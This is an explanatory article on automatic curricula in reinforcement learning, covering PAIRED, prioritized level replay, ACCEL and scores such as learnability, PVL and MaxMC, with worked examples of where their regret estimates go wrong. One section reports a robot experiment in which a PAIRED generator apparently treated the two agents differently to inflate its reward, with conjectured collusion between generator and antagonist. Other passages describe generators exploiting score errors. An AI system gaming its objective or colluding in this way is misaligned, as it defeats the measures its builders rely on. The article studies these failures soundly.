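# Unreliable regret and learnability estimates in automatic curricula

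## How an automatic curriculum chooses what an agent trains on

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward from its environment. An automatic curriculum picks the agent's practice tasks during training. Most automatic curricula give each candidate task a score meant to reflect how much the agent can still improve on it, then train the agent on the highest-scoring tasks. In theory, the best score is regret, the gap between the best possible performance on a task and the agent's own. Regret can rarely be computed, so working systems rank tasks by estimates of it or by simpler substitutes based on how often the agent succeeds.

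*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gave this family of methods its name, unsupervised environment design (UED). Early work used small mazes, simulated walkers and racing cars, while *Frontier Learning* (2026) applies much the same scheme to language models that learn to reason. A curriculum of this kind can go wrong in three ways that are easy to confuse. Its estimate of regret may be bad. A program that builds tasks to score well may end up favoring tasks where the estimate is wrong. Or regret may be the wrong thing to train on, even if it is measured exactly.

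### One maze, one reward

For example, an agent in a small grid maze might see only the squares near it and receive a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. One maze with fixed walls, start and goal is a *level*. The agent in training is the *student*, and its *policy* is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. The *generator* is whatever produces levels, and may be as simple as a routine that places walls at random.

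The total reward from one attempt is the *return*. Researchers usually discount it, shrinking the reward a little for every step the student takes, so that faster solutions get a higher return. Without the discount, the return in this maze is either 1 or 0, and the expected return is the *success rate* p, the fraction of attempts in which the student reaches the goal. Many training algorithms also learn a *critic*, a function that predicts the remaining return from what the student has observed so far. At the start of an undiscounted maze, the critic's output is an estimate of p. These algorithms already use the critic to measure whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, so a curriculum can use the critic's predictions with almost no extra computation.

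The simplest method, *domain randomisation*, samples levels at random throughout training, and it remains the usual baseline. Much of the resulting experience teaches the student little, because it comes from mazes the student has already mastered or from mazes where it never finds the goal and so gets no signal about which moves were good. In the goal-reaching tasks in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017), the current policy earned no reward on most goals. Random walls also seldom resemble a designed maze, and the students that Dennis and colleagues trained on random layouts solved none of their trials in the two hardest hand-made test mazes. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) points out that the problem grows with the space of possible levels, because useful levels become combinatorially rarer.

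Random sampling can work in some environments. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found that it produced moderately good drivers in a car-racing simulator that gives reward all along the track. It is much harder for an agent to learn this way in a maze with a single reward at the end.

A generator that instead picks the levels where the student does worst will build mazes with the goal walled in if it can put walls anywhere, because those are the mazes where the student does worst. Dennis and colleagues saw the same problem with a simulated hopping robot. They let an adversary apply extra forces to the robot's joints and capped the adversary's strength for the first 300 rounds of training. When they removed the cap, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

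Favouring tasks that an agent fails can hinder training even when those tasks are solvable, because the agent earns no reward from a task it always fails. In *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tested a rule that favoured the tasks with the lowest success rate. They drew tasks from fixed pools, so no impossible tasks could be generated. After a million training steps, the agents averaged a reward of 0.01 in both of the environments for which the paper tabulates results, while uniform random sampling reached 0.36 in one and 0.64 in the other.

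### True regret and what it guarantees

*True regret* repairs the worst-case rule by asking what was achievable:

regret = U(optimal policy) − U(student)

Here U is the expected return on a level, and the optimal policy is the best one for that level. Three mazes show how regret works, ignoring the discount. On a maze the student has mastered, regret is 1 − 1 = 0. On a maze it solves half the time, regret is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. On an impossible maze, no policy can score, so regret is 0 − 0 = 0. Random sampling treats the three mazes alike, the worst-case rule selects the impossible one, and maximizing regret selects the half-solved one.

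With the discount restored, regret also ranks easier unsolved tasks above harder ones. Suppose the student solves neither of two mazes, one with a shortest route of 10 steps and the other of 50, and the reward shrinks by 1% per step. The best possible returns are about 0.90 and 0.61, and these are also the regrets because the student gets no reward on either maze. Dennis and colleagues made the general point that when faster solutions give higher returns, regret is greatest on the easiest task the student still fails, so a generator that maximises regret has to move on to harder levels as the student improves.

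They also proved a guarantee by treating training as a game in which the generator picks levels to make regret large and the student changes its policy to make regret small. The game is in (Nash) equilibrium when neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. At equilibrium, the student follows a *minimax-regret* policy, whose regret on its worst level is as small as any policy could achieve.

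A companion theorem turns this into a claim about solving mazes. Suppose every success earns more reward than every failure, by a margin wider than the spread among successes or among failures. Suppose also that a single policy solves every solvable level. Then any minimax-regret policy also solves every solvable level. This is because a policy that solves them all has regret below the margin on every level, while a policy that fails even one has regret of at least the margin on that level.

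These conditions are hard to meet. Even the one about rewards can fail in an ordinary maze: with a discount of 1% per step, the margin is too small once a successful run can take more than about 70 steps. The game must also reach equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, who extended the guarantee to other methods in 2021, stated that they had no proof of convergence. Most importantly, the generator must maximise true regret. If it maximises an estimate instead, the game may still reach equilibrium, but the theorem no longer guarantees anything about the student it produces.

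A real system usually can't compute true regret either, because the first term of the formula requires the optimal policy for every level. For a bare maze, a route-finding program can supply it. No such program exists for a racing track or a robot simulator, where finding the optimal policy for one level is a reinforcement-learning problem in its own right, and the curriculum would have to solve it separately for thousands of candidate levels. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) calls the computation intractable in all but the simplest tasks, and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same premise. Methods therefore use a *score* instead. The two standard scores are positive value loss (PVL), which averages how far outcomes exceeded the critic's predictions, and maximum Monte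 Carlo (MaxMC), which subtracts those predictions from the highest return yet achieved on the level.

### Score, store, replay

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced PLR, the most widely used method for choosing levels by score. Part of the time, PLR draws a new random level, scores the student's attempt at it, and records the level and score. The rest of the time, it picks a recorded level, trains the student on it again, and updates its score. Later versions keep only the highest-scoring levels, in a buffer of fixed size. The original score was the critic's average absolute error. The reasoning was that the critic is accurate on levels the student always solves or always fails, and wrong on those in between.

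When PLR replays a level, it chooses mostly by the rank of the level's score rather than the score itself, and a temperature setting controls how steeply the odds fall from one rank to the next. At the temperature Jiang reports for the maze experiments, the top-ranked level gets about 99.9% of the score-based draws. Each score describes the student as it was when it last played the level, so PLR reserves a share of its replays (30% in those experiments) for a draw that favours levels the student has not played for a long time, which refreshes their scores. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still samples its stored levels this way.

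In 2021 Jiang, Dennis and colleagues introduced Robust PLR, a variant of PLR in which the student trains only on replayed levels. It still attempts new random levels, but only so that the method can score them. With this change, the equilibrium guarantee carries over, again provided that the replay step maximises true regret. In the racing simulator, Robust PLR beat ordinary PLR on tracks modelled on Formula One circuits, although it trained on half as much data.

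PLR can only replay levels that random sampling has already produced. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this limit with ACCEL, a method that makes a few small edits to a level it has just replayed, such as adding or removing a wall. The student attempts the edited level without learning from it, and ACCEL stores the level if its score is high enough. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL built complicated mazes over many rounds of editing. It assumes that a small edit changes regret only a little, so edited versions of a high-regret level are worth trying.

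The alternative is to train the generator. A neural network lays out a maze, the student attempts it, and the network receives the score as its reward, so over time it learns to lay out mazes that score well. This is hard to learn because the student keeps changing and the network must make many choices before it receives any reward. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) count more than 169 parameters that a maze-building network must set first. They also found that such networks tend to end up producing only a narrow set of designs.

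The two approaches differ greatly in how strongly they select for a score's errors. Any score will overstate regret on some levels. When PLR keeps the best of a few thousand random mazes, some will be overrated, but only ones that random sampling happens to produce. This selection is fairly mild, even if PLR strongly favours the top-ranked mazes. A trained generator has no such limit, because each update moves it towards designs that score higher. If badly overrated mazes exist, training pushes the generator towards them, however rare they are. ACCEL is somewhere in between, since repeated editing and selection can also lead to mazes that score much higher than the ones it started with.

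Mead and colleagues provide some evidence that a trained generator exploits errors in the score it is rewarded with. They trained a generator on PVL and on MaxMC, two scores that have worked well in replay methods. The resulting students were no better than those trained with domain randomisation, and generally worse. The same generator did much better with a different regret estimate as its reward, so the difficulty of training generators cannot fully explain the poor results. This does not quite prove that the generator exploited errors in the scores, because a score could also fail as a reward if it is too noisy to learn from.

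### Learnability

*Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) divides commonly used scores into regret-based and success-based ones. Success-based scores measure only how often the student succeeds, so they don't require an estimate of the best possible return. Florensa and colleagues trained their agents on "goals of intermediate difficulty", which they defined as goals with a success rate between 0.1 and 0.9. They got much the same result with any lower limit under 0.25 and any upper limit over 0.75.

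Tzannetos and colleagues replaced the band with a formula. They analysed a simple learner that chooses between two actions in one-step tasks, where practice on one task has no effect on any other. If p is the learner's success rate on a task and p* is the best achievable rate, the expected progress from one round of practice is proportional to p(1 − p/p*). When every task can be solved with certainty, p* is 1 and the expression becomes p(1 − p). In practice nobody knows p*, so they set it to 1 for all tasks. Rutherford and colleagues adopted p(1 − p), called it *learnability*, and built Sampling for Learnability (SFL) around it. They interpreted the formula as the chance of a rewarding attempt, p, times the room left for improvement, 1 − p.

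The table compares the scores, again without a discount. It adds a fourth maze, which is solvable but which the student has never solved.

| Maze | Success rate p | Worst-case score (1 − p) | True regret | Learnability p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-solved | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Solvable, never solved | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Regret and learnability agree on three of the mazes but disagree on the fourth, which is solvable but unsolved. Regret ranks it highest, while learnability scores it the same as an impossible maze. Both scores are defensible, because the student has the most to gain on that maze but earns no reward there to learn from until it reaches the goal. Learnability, too, is only a stand-in for improvement. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey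 of agents that set their own goals, describes intermediate difficulty as a proxy for long-term improvement.

Measuring learnability can take a lot of simulated experience, because estimating the success rate p requires repeated attempts at every candidate level. Tzannetos and colleagues compared a version of their curriculum that measured success rates directly with one that estimated them using the critic. In a task where the agent steers a point through a gate, the average reward was 0.84 with direct measurement and 0.71 with the critic, but direct measurement used about 17 million simulation steps instead of one million. In a grid-puzzle environment, the rewards were 0.76 and 0.71, and direct measurement used 34 million steps.

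## PAIRED: estimating regret with a second agent

Dennis and colleagues proposed PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) in 2020. It replaces the unknown best policy in the regret formula with a second learning agent. Both agents play every level, and the gap between their returns is the estimate of regret.

### How the method works

PAIRED trains three neural networks at once. The *protagonist* is the student. The *antagonist* is a second agent with the same design and the same limited view of the maze. The generator builds the levels. One round of training has four steps:

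1. The generator lays out a level. In the maze experiments it placed the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 walls, on a grid of 169 squares.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt that level several times.
3. The program takes the antagonist's highest return and subtracts the protagonist's average return.
4. The generator and the antagonist update their networks to make this difference larger, and the protagonist updates its own to make it smaller.

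The estimate is therefore a maximum minus a mean:

estimated regret = max(antagonist's returns) − mean(protagonist's returns)

The generator earns a reward only when the antagonist does well on a level and the protagonist does not. Walling in the goal earns it nothing, because both agents then score zero. Dennis and colleagues found that using the antagonist's best attempt made the signal less noisy and gave more accurate credit for hard but solvable levels. In their best runs, they also replaced negative regret estimates with zero.

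The protagonist can't change the antagonist's return, so it can shrink the gap only by earning more reward itself. In principle, it therefore makes no difference whether the two agents train on the gap or on the ordinary reward for reaching the goal. But when Dennis and colleagues compared the options, agents trained on ordinary reward learned to solve longer mazes. The authors suspected that the gap was too noisy, since it also varies with the other agent's luck. Even so, their main tests on unseen mazes used agents trained on the gap.

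In those tests, PAIRED's protagonists solved 40% of trials in a hand-made labyrinth and 18% in a hand-made maze. These were the two test environments that students trained on random layouts never solved. Students trained against a worst-case generator solved 10% of trials in the labyrinth and none in the maze. Each percentage comes from only 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs.

The results also depended heavily on how the generator built its mazes. In an alternative design, it filled in the grid square by square. The longest routes the agents learned to solve then averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the paper's design. The paper's explanation is that an untrained generator of this kind mostly produces impossible mazes. Both agents score zero on those, so the generator has nothing to learn from.

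### Where the estimate errs

If the estimate compared the two agents' expected returns, it could never exceed true regret, because the antagonist can't do better than the best possible policy. But it could be far too low. Suppose the best possible return on a level is 1 and both agents score 0.2 on every attempt. The estimated regret is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, while the true regret is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The estimate measures only how far the antagonist is ahead of the protagonist, so it misses anything that neither agent can do.

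*Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which applies PAIRED to tasks assembled from many parts, notes that if both agents fail, the regret estimate is zero and the generator gets no signal to make the tasks easier.

Taking the antagonist's best attempt can cause the opposite error. Suppose every policy wins a level half the time, by chance alone. With four attempts, the antagonist wins at least once with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94. The protagonist's mean is 0.5, so the estimated regret averages 0.44. The true regret is 0, because no policy can do better. More attempts push the estimate towards 0.5.

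The same arithmetic applies to an ordinary maze that both agents solve half the time. The true regret there is 0.5, so 0.44 is a good estimate. The table gives the average estimate for two equally skilled agents with four attempts each, where a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0.

| Level | Success rate of both agents | True regret | PAIRED's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-solved maze | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
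| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Solvable maze, never solved | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Impossible maze | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When each agent makes two attempts, the average estimate is 1 − (1 − p)² − p = p(1 − p), which is the learnability. As the number of attempts grows, the estimate approaches 1 − p, the true regret of a solvable maze, unless the agents never succeed (p = 0), in which case it stays at zero.

These errors also limit the equilibrium guarantee. Dennis and colleagues proved that PAIRED's protagonist has a minimax-regret policy if the game reaches equilibrium and the generator and antagonist coordinate, meaning that they could not widen the gap even by changing the level and the antagonist's policy together. An ordinary equilibrium does not require this coordination.

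The PAIRED paper proves only that, without coordination, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level at equilibrium. The protagonist could close any positive gap by copying the antagonist's policy, so no level can have one at equilibrium. This guarantees little if the antagonist is weak.

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) questions whether the analysis describes PAIRED's training. The proof treats training as a game in which each side chooses among complete strategies, with payoffs that make an equilibrium mathematically well behaved. PAIRED instead adjusts neural network weights in small steps, and the resulting objective lacks the properties the proof relies on.

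### The generator that treated the two agents differently

PAIRED's estimate also assumes that both agents face the same task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their builders, describes a robotics experiment in which this assumption did not hold.

Dennis and colleagues tried to use PAIRED to train a simulated robot to move, but training did not work. The generator applied forces to the robot by changing the resistance of a joint, and it could do so during an attempt. It appeared to distinguish between the two agents, applying noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. This widened the measured gap, as both the generator and the antagonist were trained to do.

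This can badly distort the estimate. Suppose the forces on the protagonist are so strong that no policy could score more than 0.1, and the protagonist scores 0.1. The antagonist faces weak forces and scores 0.9. The estimated regret is 0.8, although the protagonist's true regret under the forces it faces is 0.

The researchers did not establish the full mechanism, but Dharna and colleagues conjecture that once the two agents had begun to move differently, the robot's current state may have been enough to identify which agent was in control. The generator could then have applied stronger forces in the states more typical of the protagonist. The antagonist might even have learned to return to states that the generator could recognise, in which case the generator and antagonist would have been colluding. The account gives no measurements, so it is evidence that the failure happened but not of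 its size or frequency.

This failure can arise when a generator can react to an agent during an attempt. The robot experiment that Dennis and colleagues published in 2020 avoids it because the generator received only the time step, not the robot's state, and both agents received the same forces. The mazes also avoid it because the generator finishes each one before either agent moves.

### An antagonist that never learned to use keys

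PAIRED's estimate misses regret on tasks that require a skill neither agent has, and this flaw is harder to fix. In a 2026 comparison, Mead and colleagues trained PAIRED on plain mazes and on mazes that also contain a key and a locked door. In plain mazes, it performed much like domain randomisation, which solved 76% of trials on the hand-made test set. When the test mazes required the key, PAIRED performed extremely poorly, while domain randomisation solved 52%. PAIRED also took about 23.5 hours per run, twice as long as domain randomisation and more than three times as long as PLR.

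In most random mazes with a key and a door, the agent can ignore both and walk to the goal. Mead and colleagues argue that PAIRED gave its generator little reward for building the rare mazes where the agent needs the key. Such a maze scores well only if the antagonist solves it, but the antagonist had trained on the same levels as the protagonist and was unlikely to have learned to use keys either. A random generator at least produces some of these mazes by chance.

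If this explanation is right, the result is an example of the coordination failure that the stronger theorem rules out by assumption. The generator gains from building key mazes only if the antagonist can already solve them, and the antagonist learns to solve them only if the generator builds them. Neither gains by changing alone, so both can keep their current strategies while the protagonist's true regret on key mazes remains high.

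Some of PAIRED's trouble may come from the difficulty of training a generator to lay out whole mazes in advance, whatever score it is trained on, rather than from the antagonist. Mead and colleagues also trained such a generator using a regret estimate with no antagonist, and its students solved only 8% of trials on the key mazes.

### Repairs to the estimate

Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to fix PAIRED in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*. They trained agents to log in, fill in forms, shop and book flights on artificial websites. The generator assembled each site from 40 kinds of component, such as text boxes, menus and buttons. The original PAIRED failed to learn in this setting. They attribute this partly to the two agents earning very similar rewards early in training, which left the generator with almost no signal.

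Their first change was to stop fixing which agent is the antagonist. In *Flexible PAIRED*, each agent makes one attempt, and whichever does better counts as the antagonist:

estimated regret = max(A, B) − (A + B)/2

A and B are the two agents' returns. The estimate is half the absolute difference between them, so it is never negative. If a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, and both agents have the same success rate p, the estimate averages p(1 − p), so this version too reduces to learnability. It shares the original's weakness of estimating zero regret when both agents fail.

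For the second change, Gur and colleagues dealt with that problem directly by adding a term that pushes the generator to use more components when the better agent earns positive rewards, and fewer when its rewards are negative. With both changes, the agents succeeded more than 80% of the time on the easiest of four difficulty levels, and they outperformed agents trained on random sites or on a fixed schedule of increasing difficulty. The new term also improved the original PAIRED, but it adjusts difficulty and doesn't make the regret estimate more accurate.

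The flexible estimate did not carry over well to mazes. Dennis and colleagues had tested a similar version in 2020 and found that it beat random and worst-case training but did worse than the original PAIRED. They pointed out that if the antagonist's role keeps switching between agents, the generator can't coordinate with it.

### Repairs to the training

Mediratta and colleagues focused on how the three networks learn and identified two problems. First, the generator produced a narrow range of designs, which in mazes often meant nearly empty grids. Second, in the car-racing simulator, the protagonist fell behind the antagonist and never recovered. The generator kept producing simple tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist could not. After five million training steps, the protagonist still could not drive simple round tracks, which the antagonist drove easily even though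 both had trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks.

The racing failure occurred because the protagonist did not learn from tracks where its regret was real and large. The antagonist's success on those tracks proved that a much higher return was possible, so the failure did not come from a bad estimate. Even with a perfect measure of regret, the curriculum could have kept choosing the same tracks.

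To address the narrowing problem, the authors gave the generator and both agents an *entropy bonus*, a small reward for keeping choices varied. To help the protagonist that fell behind, they added *behavioural cloning*, which trains one agent to imitate another's choices. The protagonist copies the antagonist in the one-way version, and each copies the other in the two-way version. The table gives average results on 20 tracks modelled on Formula One circuits and on 12 test mazes. The two maze columns differ in how many walls the generator could place during training.

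| Version | Racing return | Maze success, 25 walls | Maze success, 0–60 walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PAIRED | 26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Entropy bonus | 498 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| One-way copying | 129 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Two-way copying | 220 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Bonus and one-way copying | 386 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Bonus and two-way copying | 641 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Replay method, for comparison | 531 (Robust PLR) | 0.64 (Robust PLR) | 0.61 (ACCEL) |

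The entropy bonus helped in every setting. Copying was less reliable, and two-way copying on its own made the maze results worse. A different combination did best in each setting, so these results do not establish a single repaired version of PAIRED that could be used in a new environment without tuning. The strongest result was in racing, where the version with the bonus and two-way copying beat Robust PLR on 19 of the 20 tracks. In mazes, the best repaired versions came close to the replay methods but did not beat them, although the ACCEL results in the last column come from 400 million training steps, compared with 250 million for the PAIRED versions.

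The improvement may be somewhat smaller than it looks, for two reasons. The settings were chosen using three of the 20 tracks and three of the 12 mazes, which also count towards the averages. The original PAIRED in the table also had no entropy bonus. Dennis and colleagues had used one for the generator in their own tests on unseen mazes, so part of the repair was a return to an earlier setting.

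Mediratta and colleagues also came close to testing the estimate by itself. They replaced the trained generator with ACCEL's random editing, but ranked the mazes by the gap between antagonist and protagonist. Ordinary ACCEL, which ranked them by positive value loss, reached an average success rate of 0.61, compared with 0.50 for the antagonist-based version and 0.36 for a flexible version. This suggests that the estimate is a weaker guide than positive value loss even when no generator is trained to maximise it. However, the 0.50 figure is uncertain, since it comes from five runs with a standard error of 0.14.

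The version with random editing reached 0.79 over ten runs when one-way copying was added, against 0.75 for ACCEL, a difference within the margin of error. Copying also lets the protagonist learn directly from the antagonist, so the gain may not come from better-chosen mazes.

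## Positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo: what the two formulas measure

PAIRED estimates how high a return is possible on a level by training a second agent alongside the student. Positive value loss (PVL) and maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) use only the student's attempts and its critic. Jiang and colleagues proposed both in 2021 to replace PLR's original score, the critic's average absolute error. They argued that the original score does not generally correspond to regret and that, over long training, it can push the student towards policies with highly variable results.

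### The two formulas

PVL starts from the *temporal-difference error*, or TD-error, which measures how far one step changed the outlook:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here V(sₜ) is the critic's prediction at step t, rₜ is the reward for that step, and γ is the discount factor, which equals 1 when there is no discount. If the prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.7 over a step with no reward and no discount, the TD-error is +0.2.

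A single step says little about a whole attempt, so *generalised advantage estimation* adds up the TD-errors from step t onwards, giving later ones less weight:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ, which lies between 0 and 1, trades one kind of error for another, as Jiang explains. At λ = 0, only δₜ remains, so any error in the critic's next prediction carries directly into the result. At λ = 1, the later predictions cancel out. The result is then the return the student went on to collect minus V(sₜ), which varies a lot from one attempt to the next.

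PVL averages Aₜ over the steps of an attempt and counts negative values as zero:

PVL = average over t of max(Aₜ, 0)

MaxMC uses R_max, the highest return the student has yet achieved on the level:

MaxMC = average over t of (R_max − V(sₜ))

Comparing R_max with V(sₜ) suits a maze, where all the reward comes at the end. On a racing track, R_max includes reward from the whole lap, while V(sₜ) predicts only the reward still to come, so Jiang and colleagues compared R_max with the prediction at the start, V(s₀). Mead and colleagues make the stronger claim that MaxMC works only where reward arrives at the final step.

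Jiang and colleagues called PVL "highly biased" because it scores a level using the returns of the current policy, which may be far from the best one. They also noted that ignoring shortfalls makes the choice of levels optimistic. They presented MaxMC as removing some of this bias, since it keeps the highest return the student has achieved on a level even when the current policy does worse. But MaxMC still cannot account for returns that the student has never reached.

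### Why others adopted them

In 2021, Jiang and colleagues supported the scores with evidence of how well the resulting students performed. They trained students on mazes with up to 25 walls and on randomly drawn racing tracks, then tested them on eight kinds of unseen maze and on 20 tracks modelled on Formula One circuits. They also tried a hybrid, REPAIRED, which adds replay to PAIRED's trained generator. The table gives average test returns over ten runs.

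| Method | Score in mazes | Maze return | Score in racing | Racing return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | none | 0.4 | none | 341 |
| PAIRED | antagonist gap | 0.2 | antagonist gap | 19 |
| REPAIRED | MaxMC | 0.4 | MaxMC | 293 |
| PLR | MaxMC | 0.5 | PVL | 408 |
| Robust PLR | MaxMC | 0.6 | PVL | 534 |

Robust PLR beat a published racing agent that had trained for more than 400 times as many steps and averaged 477. These are strong results for a method that needs little compute, and PVL and MaxMC soon became standard scores. ACCEL used PVL, and by 2026 Mead and colleagues described the two as the most common scores for replay.

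However, the experiments don't show that either score measures regret. Jiang and colleagues never compared the scores with true regret, although a route-finding program could have computed the best possible return for each maze. They also didn't report results for PLR with its original score, or with stored levels replayed in random order, so some of the gain may come from replay itself. They chose between PVL and MaxMC by searching for the settings that gave the best results. This is a reasonable way to build a system, but it doesn't explain why MaxMC worked better in mazes and PVL worked better for PLR in racing.

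The advantage also depended on the random mazes having fairly few walls. When the generator could place up to 50 walls and training ran for 500 million steps, domain randomisation and all the replay methods solved nearly every test maze except two kinds, and they performed about equally well on those two.

### What the scores measure in a simple maze

Suppose a maze gives a reward of 1 at the goal, with no discount and λ = 1, and the critic predicts the same value, v, at every step.

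Suppose v is 0.8 and the student reaches the goal in three moves. The first two moves earn nothing and leave the prediction at 0.8, so their TD-errors are 0. The third earns 1 and ends the attempt, so its TD-error is 1 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.2. The TD-errors from any step to the end sum to 0.2, so PVL is also 0.2. If the student runs out of time instead, the last TD-error is 0 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, so every sum is −0.8 and PVL is 0.

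More generally, a success gives a PVL of 1 − v and a failure gives 0. For a student with success rate p:

expected PVL = p(1 − v)

MaxMC depends on whether the student has ever solved the maze, because R_max is 0 until the first success and 1 from then on:

MaxMC = −v before the first success, and 1 − v afterwards

When the critic is accurate, v = p. Expected PVL is then p(1 − p), which is learnability, and MaxMC is 1 − p for any maze the student has solved at least once, which is that maze's true regret.

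Even with a perfect critic, PVL estimates learnability rather than regret. The difference is large for hard levels. A maze that the student solves one time in ten has a true regret of 0.9 but a learnability of 0.09.

Suppose instead that the critic predicts 0.8 for every maze. The table compares the two cases, with PVL averaged over many attempts.

| Maze | p | True regret | PVL, accurate critic | MaxMC, accurate critic | PVL, v = 0.8 | MaxMC, v = 0.8 |
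|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Half-solved | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Rarely solved | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Solvable, never solved | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |

With the uniform critic, PVL ranks the three solved mazes in reverse order of regret. This happens for any constant v below 1, because p(1 − v) is the success rate multiplied by a fixed positive number. MaxMC gives all three the same score, so it doesn't distinguish a mastered maze from one the student nearly always fails. It also gives the solvable but unsolved maze −0.8, the lowest score in the table, although that maze has the highest regret.

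When PLR draws levels by rank, these small gaps matter as much as large ones would.

Real critics fall between these two extremes. Suppose each prediction lies part of the way from 0.8 to the maze's real success rate. Under PVL, the half-solved maze overtakes the mastered one only when the predictions cover about 29% of that distance, and the rarely solved maze does so only at about 67%. MaxMC orders the three solved mazes correctly as soon as the predictions move any distance toward the real rates. It is therefore less sensitive to critic error, at least when the errors follow this pattern. Random errors could still put the mazes in the wrong order.

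### Why a well-trained critic can still be wrong

Even a well-trained critic can be poor in a maze, because the student sees only part of the level. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the student saw a 7-by-7 patch of a maze with 169 interior squares. If the critic has only the student's observations, it must make the same first prediction for any two mazes that look the same from the starting square.

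Suppose one of two such mazes has a short corridor to the goal and the student always solves it, while the other has a hidden labyrinth that the student solves 20% of the time. If the mazes are equally common in training, a perfectly fitted critic will predict 0.6 for both, the average of the two success rates. At the first step, the expected PVL is then 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 for the easy maze and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for the labyrinth. Their true regrets are 0 and 0.8, and more training on the same observations would not remove the error.

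The student's network has a memory, so its predictions can improve as it explores. Both scores average over the whole attempt, so these later predictions can reduce the effect of the initial mistake. How much they reduce it depends on how soon the student sees something that distinguishes the two mazes.

In Robust PLR, the student learns only from replayed levels, so the critic's predictions for a new random maze come from experience on mazes the curriculum has already selected. If those mazes are unusually easy or hard, the predictions for new mazes may be too high or too low.

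### How a preference for solvable levels becomes a preference for easy ones

A good regret estimate should give impossible levels a low score. PVL and MaxMC both do this without explicitly testing whether a level is solvable, because a high score requires a high return. Mead and colleagues point out that, in practice, this requirement also favours levels that the student already solves often, a bias that Rutherford and colleagues had examined in robot navigation.

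This bias arises because PVL leaves out shortfalls. PLR's original score, which PVL replaced, included both shortfalls and successes, so its expected value in the simple maze is p(1 − v) + (1 − p)v. With an accurate critic, this equals 2p(1 − p), twice the learnability, so it ranks levels exactly as expected PVL does.

The two scores differ when the critic is wrong. With v = 0.8 everywhere, the original score correctly ranks the mastered maze (0.2) below the half-solved one (0.5) and the rarely solved one (0.74). But it gives 0.8 to both the impossible maze and the solvable maze that the student has never solved. Dropping the shortfalls prevents impossible mazes from scoring high, but it also removes the part of the score that rises with difficulty.

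Mead and colleagues object to PVL on similar grounds. Maximising it means looking for situations where the student does better than predicted. They find this intuitively at odds with regret, since a challenging level is more likely to turn out worse than predicted. In the simple maze, the objection would not apply if the critic were accurate, because positive and negative surprises would both average p(1 − p) in size, but critics are often wrong. Mead and colleagues' score, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), counts the shortfalls instead, and needs a separate rule to exclude levels that the student has never solved.

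### Few attempts and lucky ones

In the simple maze, MaxMC equals true regret only after the student has solved the level. Mead and colleagues note that MaxMC needs enough attempts for R_max to come close to the best possible return, and that a high return is unlikely on the hardest levels. A student that succeeds one time in ten needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success.

The problem is worst when a level is new. With an accurate critic, MaxMC after one attempt is 1 − p with probability p and −p with probability 1 − p, so it averages zero for any p. After n attempts, the average is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − p, which approaches true regret only when n is large. PAIRED's estimate has the same average when its two agents are equally skilled, except that it uses the antagonist's attempts where MaxMC uses the student's own past attempts.

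A new level may not get a long series of attempts. In the mazes that Jiang and colleagues used, the program collected 256 steps of experience at a time and a failed attempt lasted 250, so there was room for only one full failure. Once the buffer is full, a new level gets in only if it scores higher than the stored level that PLR is least likely to replay. A hard maze that the student fails on its first visit gets a negative MaxMC and will usually be rejected, so the student never gets the later attempts that might have revealed its regret. If the student gets one attempt at each new maze, it will solve half of the mazes that it has an even chance of solving, but only a tenth of the rarely solved ones.

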